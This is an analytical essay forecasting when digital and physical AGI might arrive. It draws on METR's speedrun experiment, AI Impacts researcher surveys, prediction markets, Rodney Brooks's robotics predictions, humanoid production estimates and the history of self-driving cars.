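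An experiment by METR earlier in 2026 had less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real gains. METR calls the budget at which people become the better investment the "expenditure horizon", and the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

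The experiment doesn't contradict the November study, because its models were older than the ones Anthropic's staff were using in October and they worked alone, whereas METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The experiment does show that fairly recent models, working alone, could add only a little to research that experts had already advanced a long way.

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Most of their methods then give a date between early 2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Several of these results start from the same estimate, so they aren't independent. In August, the team's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The team is still working out why the model failed, and it could now be wrong in the other direction.

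A forecast for the whole decade can assume a smaller research speedup from AI than the AI Futures Project's forecast requires. If AI made research 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, ten years would produce 13 years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace.

### What a milestone in the lab would change

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Arvind Narayanan (2026) said that his view of AI as a normal technology holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He argued that no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work, because adoption takes time.

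This objection applies more to forecasts of mass unemployment than to forecasts of digital AGI. It would count against digital AGI only if systems had to spend years in real workplaces before they could do the jobs.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easy to confuse with forecasts of its effect on employment. On Astral Codex Ten, one commenter quoted a 25% chance by 2027 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and challenged anyone who believed it to bet at three to one that employment in those fields would be collapsing by the end of that year. Those odds are fair for a 25% chance, but someone who believed the forecast could still sensibly refuse the bet, because employers might take years to adopt a system that could already do the work.

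## Forecasts of physical AGI by 2036

No well-known forecast directly predicts when physical AGI will arrive. The closest are surveys of AI researchers, who in the latest round gave dates of 2042 and 2098 for two events that seem nearly the same. Other forecasters use a single physical task as the test or predict particular robot skills. Some people expect digital AGI to solve robotics itself, which would make all these dates obsolete.

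### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the research group's survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round has asked about two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour** arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

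*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026, and the figures given here for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

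| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions cover desk work and physical work, since "every task" includes laying bricks and bathing patients and "every occupation" includes accountancy. The gap between the earlier and later dates therefore doesn't measure how far robots lag behind AI that can do desk work.

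The dates are also arguably in the wrong order. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do the jobs made up of those tasks. Someone who thinks a job is more than its separate tasks might expect the date for jobs to be a little later, but hardly 56 years later.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out differences between the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may well lead people to choose a later date. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

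Forecasts also varied with the format of the answer. In 2023, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among researchers who named the year it would reach a given probability, and 34 years away among those who gave the probability for a given year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment would explain a long delay, but the question explicitly excluded adoption.

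The forecast for 2036 depends heavily on the question asked. In 2023 the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28% by the end of 2036. The same researchers gave full automation of labour less than a 10% chance by then. This lower figure has barely changed since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed that year gave full automation a 10% chance within 20 years, or by 2036.

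Both milestones are harder to reach than physical AGI, which has to match a competent worker in 99% of jobs but doesn't have to beat people at everything. The last few per cent can make a big difference to the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected AI to be able to automate 90% of them in 25 years, or by about 2043, and 99% in 50 years, or by about 2068.

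Respondents to these surveys know about AI research, but not necessarily about forecasting or robots. For the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and that the answers were more than 18 months old at publication.

In 2023 the researchers placed proving publishable mathematical theorems, solving a Millennium Prize problem and installing the wiring in a house among the most distant tasks. OpenAI has since proposed a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, while robots still have trouble loading a dishwasher. The researchers seem to have been too cautious about mental work, but that doesn't show that they made the same mistake about wiring.

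### A model car in 2032

The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" is much earlier. A March 2026 copy of the question's page, preserved by Longterm Wiki, shows an estimate of September 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters. But the question's only physical task is building a model car, so someone who accepts that date should expect physical AGI later.

A small betting market on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, uses the same criteria but shows an expected date in 2036. The two sites may disagree less than this suggests, because Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus normally reports a median. If forecasters gave 2032 a 90% chance and 2080 a 10% chance, the median would be 2032 and the average almost 2037.

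### Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who thinks developers are neglecting touch, has published predictions with specific dates since January 2018 and scores them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeated a newer prediction that robots' usable dexterity will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism. If he is right about dexterity, physical AGI won't arrive by 2036, because too many jobs depend on good hands.

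Brooks reviewed his older predictions in mid-2026. The last column of the table gives his own assessment, from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Ability | Prediction from 2018 | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Still open |
| Getting around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
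| Helping elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one of these |
| Carrying a parcel from a van into a house | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks's record is good, but in most of these predictions he claims only that something won't happen before a certain year. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would look accurate for decades. His successes show that he hasn't been too pessimistic so far, but they don't show that he knows when robots will acquire these skills.

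Brooks has also graded one relevant prediction of his own generously. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, appears to run such a service already. Brooks keeps the prediction open because people help Waymo's cars remotely, which he says is not what companies originally promised. His point about autonomy is reasonable, but a passenger would think the prediction had failed.

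Few other forecasters have as much experience with robots as Brooks. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and another delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories. His current company makes mobile warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt the value of humanoids.

### What robot makers promised

Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot for warehouse work, aims to make 10,000 robots a year at its factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the factory currently makes between 150 and 500 a year, at most 5% of the target.

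Brooks cites a more ambitious claim from another humanoid company's chief executive, who said that humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030. The United States has about 130 million households, so that would take about 13 million robots, or about 800 times as many humanoids as Denain and Rivière estimate were built worldwide in 2025.

The companies' targets also concern production and sales, not usefulness. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids today can't do much useful work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. At the end of 2025, Brooks wrote that all the makers' plans for robots in customers' homes involved a person steering the robots remotely. Some executives have become more cautious. Brooks quotes press interviews in which Agility's chief technology officer said the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful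 work, and another executive, a company founder, compared today's humanoids to Apple's failed Newton handheld computer.

### Would digital AGI bring physical AGI soon after?

All of these forecasts could be too late if digital AGI arrives first and then speeds up robotics. The argument has three premises:

1. A digital AGI could do robotics research.
2. The main obstacle to capable robots is their software, not their hardware or a shortage of data.
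3. Factories could build robots quickly once the software worked.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that doing every remote job already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to predict how objects will behave, because some remote workers are animators and mechanical engineers. He says an AI with those skills would need only a machine to control. He doesn't think current systems are close to AGI, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

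#### Robotics research

Researchers can do much of their robotics work remotely, including designing models, writing training software and analysing results from a robot in another city. Thousands of copies of a digital AGI could do this work at once. But someone in the laboratory would still have to repair broken grippers and put objects back in place after each trial, and greater intelligence would not shorten the ten minutes a robot needs to complete a ten-minute test.

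Simulation would remove some of this delay. At the speed the Shanghai team reached with the BEHAVIOR chores, 100,000 graphics processors would produce 100,000 years of practice in a year, which is the size of the data gap Ken Goldberg describes. But the practice would be only as good as the simulator. A digital AGI might write a better simulator, but it would have to check the results against real objects.

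Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. He is describing research by people. Suppose that robotics is still 15 years of such research away from physical AGI on the day digital AGI arrives, and that building the robots and trying them out in jobs takes another two years, which AI can't shorten. The delay between digital and physical AGI is then:

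delay = 15 ÷ research speed-up + 2

| Research speed-up | Delay | Digital AGI needed by, for physical AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 years | Mid-2027 |
| 5 times | 5 years | End of 2031 |
| 10 times | 3.5 years | Mid-2033 |

The 15 and the 2 are only assumptions, but they show how much the forecast depends on the speed-up. Even a digital AGI that arrived in 2030 would come too late for physical AGI by 2036 if it only doubled the pace of robotics. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's researchers, unlike roboticists, didn't have to wait for robots. But today's models fall well short of digital AGI, which could presumably help far more.

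Few AI researchers seem to assume a very fast speed-up. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would accelerate dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The machines in that question can already do every physical task, so a digital AGI might have less effect at first.

#### Software or hardware

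Binder draws largely on historical evidence to argue that hardware isn't the obstacle. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. This suggests that a robot may not need anything like a human hand.

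A welder who works with a prosthetic hook is good evidence against the claim that all skilled work needs touch. But he often has another hand, and he can feel the hook's cable pull against his body. The historical remote-controlled machines did selected jobs with expensive equipment and skilled operators. They show that such hardware can do some difficult work, but not that one affordable set of robot bodies can do nearly all jobs at a human pace. In the teleoperation experiments, robots were far slower than people.

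Slowness matters less to Binder's economic argument. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A robot seven times slower would still do so in 42 weeks, before repairs and computing. But at the prices in the *JustRUA* experiment, having GPT-6 Astra control a robot would cost over $2,200 per hour of movement, about 75 times the wage in Binder's example. That cancels the saving today, though the obstacle may be temporary because computing costs have been falling fast.

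Safety is a hardware problem that better software may not solve. Brooks argues that the danger of a walking robot falling on someone rises roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot twice as heavy would be about eight times as dangerous. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but these are too weak to support an elderly person getting out of bed. Brooks and Binder both expect many successful robots not to look human. Wheels, for example, would reduce the risk of falling, but they wouldn't help a robot care worker follow a client upstairs.

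#### An industrial explosion without physical AGI

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how fast physical production could grow once AI can do the thinking and robot factories can build more robot factories. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI would first direct human workers, then autonomous machines would replicate themselves, and finally factories would assemble products atom by atom. They discuss a case for physical output eventually doubling every week.

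Human workers do the physical work in the first phase, so industry could expand a great deal before physical AGI existed. For example, a novice electrician could wear a camera while a digital AGI tells her which wire to connect. She might work nearly as well as an expert, but the job would still require her hands. A rise in factory output would therefore be poor evidence that robots could replace people.

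The later phases need machines that can build and maintain other machines. Binder estimates how quickly they could do this, using US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then calculates how fast such an economy could grow at most by reinvesting its output. With 2017 production methods, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. The tables are good evidence that materials and machinery wouldn't prevent very fast growth, but the calculation assumes that robots can already replace the workers, which is the capability in dispute.

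A reader of the Forethought essay raised a different problem, that ordinary robots depend on complicated worldwide supply chains. A robot factory can't copy itself if it has to wait for a part from another country. The reader proposed living "biorobots", pointing out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. Biorobots would avoid the supply chain, but the technology to make them doesn't exist.

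Binder answers a related objection, that AI may be unable to automate some tasks. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This supports his case for fast growth but weakens the link between fast growth and physical AGI. An economy that still needs people for 5% of its work can grow enormously without meeting a standard that requires robots to be capable of 99% of jobs.

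Binder also expects factories to change around the machines, with tools mounted directly on robot arms, so the machines wouldn't have to work in places built for people. He says that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast his industrial economy could grow. The physical standard includes babysitters and doesn't allow employers to rebuild the workplace, so Binder could be right about an industrial explosion even if physical AGI came much later.

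### How long would it take to build 10 million robots a year?

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Reaching 10 million a year means multiplying output by 625, which takes a little over nine doublings:

log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 9.3

If output doubled every year, it would reach about 8.2 million in 2034 and 16.4 million in 2035, passing 10 million in the tenth year. The table compares this with other rates of growth.

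| Rate of growth | Time to double | First year above 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 2030 |
| US fighter planes in the Second World War | 8 months | 2032 |
| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 2033 |
| Doubling every year | 12 months | 2035 |
| US car output, 1900–1916 | 22 months | 2043 |
| Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket | 26 months | 2045 |
| Industrial robot arms, 2022–2025 | 98 months | 2101 |

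The early car industry is a demanding comparison for humanoids. American factories made about 4,000 cars in 1900 and about 1.5 million in 1916, a period in which Ford introduced the moving assembly line. Humanoid production would have to grow nearly twice as fast to double every year. Brooks gives the rocket figure, 38% annual growth for eight years, as an example of a very high rate for a complex technology.

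The number of humanoids has recently grown faster than any of these, but Denain and Rivière are wary of extrapolating the trend. It is easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and research laboratories and marketing departments will buy only a limited number.

They also examined whether a shortage of factories or parts could limit production. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A simple humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, so existing suppliers could support at most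 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot, so the robots best suited to nursing or plumbing would also be among the hardest to mass-produce.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared, Denain and Rivière think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the expansion, so it could later speed up if robots helped to build robots. These estimates support the premise that production could be quick if someone first makes a robot worth buying in such numbers.

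But physical AGI requires far fewer than 10 million robots. A few thousand would be enough for the year-long safety trial described earlier, and the world already builds that many. A larger fleet would help developers collect data, but even 100,000 robots is well below the limit now set by the supply of reducers. Production therefore affects when physical AGI arrives much less than it affects when most people would notice it. If the world made 10 million robots a year and each did the work of three people, it would take 33 years to build enough to do the work of a billion people.

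### What self-driving cars suggest

AI developers have spent more time and money on driving than on any other physical job. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one travelled about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock city with traffic. Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 13 years later, in 2020.

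Progress after that was uneven. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, suspended its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that the sceptics had been proved right in San Francisco, where the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. Yet by 2025 Waymo was operating in five major cities, and Brooks expects it to meet its goal of ten in 2026. However, Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

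Self-driving cars took 13 years to get from the 2007 race in a mock city to the first public taxi service, which gives a rough basis for forecasting robots. Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar kitchens are perhaps the equivalent of that race, because they show a range of skills in realistic surroundings but not yet a dependable service. If π0.7's 2026 results mark the same stage, the first household robots that work without a person steering them would arrive in about 2039, or in 2032 or 2033 if robotics moves twice as fast. These robots would be comparable to a taxi service in one city and would still fall short of physical AGI.

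The comparison also shows how long people can remain part of a service that looks autonomous. Waymo has automated most of the driving but not yet the whole of a taxi driver's job. According to Brooks, it has staff who answer passengers, staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A taxi driver would have closed the door herself and treated the dark lights as stop signs.

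Epoch AI rates robot readiness on a scale from severely limited skills in a laboratory, through reliable laboratory results and pilot projects, to commercial use of proven value. Waymo is near the top. According to Brooks, robots can't yet reliably help an elderly person out of bed, even in a laboratory. Physical AGI would require robots to reach the top of the scale in nearly every physical job.

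Driving is a pessimistic guide for several reasons. A car has to be extremely safe from its first day on a public road, whereas a robot can start by sorting laundry in a closed room, where mistakes do little harm. The engineers of 2007 also lacked models that had learned from the web what a pedestrian or a dishwasher is. And nobody working on self-driving cars had a digital AGI to help, which is the main reason to think that robots could go from demonstration to service in much less than 13 years.

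In other ways, driving is an optimistic precedent for physical AGI. Carmakers had already spent a century refining the car before software had to control it, and nobody has yet built an equally good robotic hand. Driving uses a few controls, follows published rules and mostly consists of avoiding contact with things, while a cook or a nurse touches things all day. Most importantly, driving is only one occupation, and physical AGI would have to do many. A company that automated another physical job every year, starting now, would have automated ten by the end of 2036.
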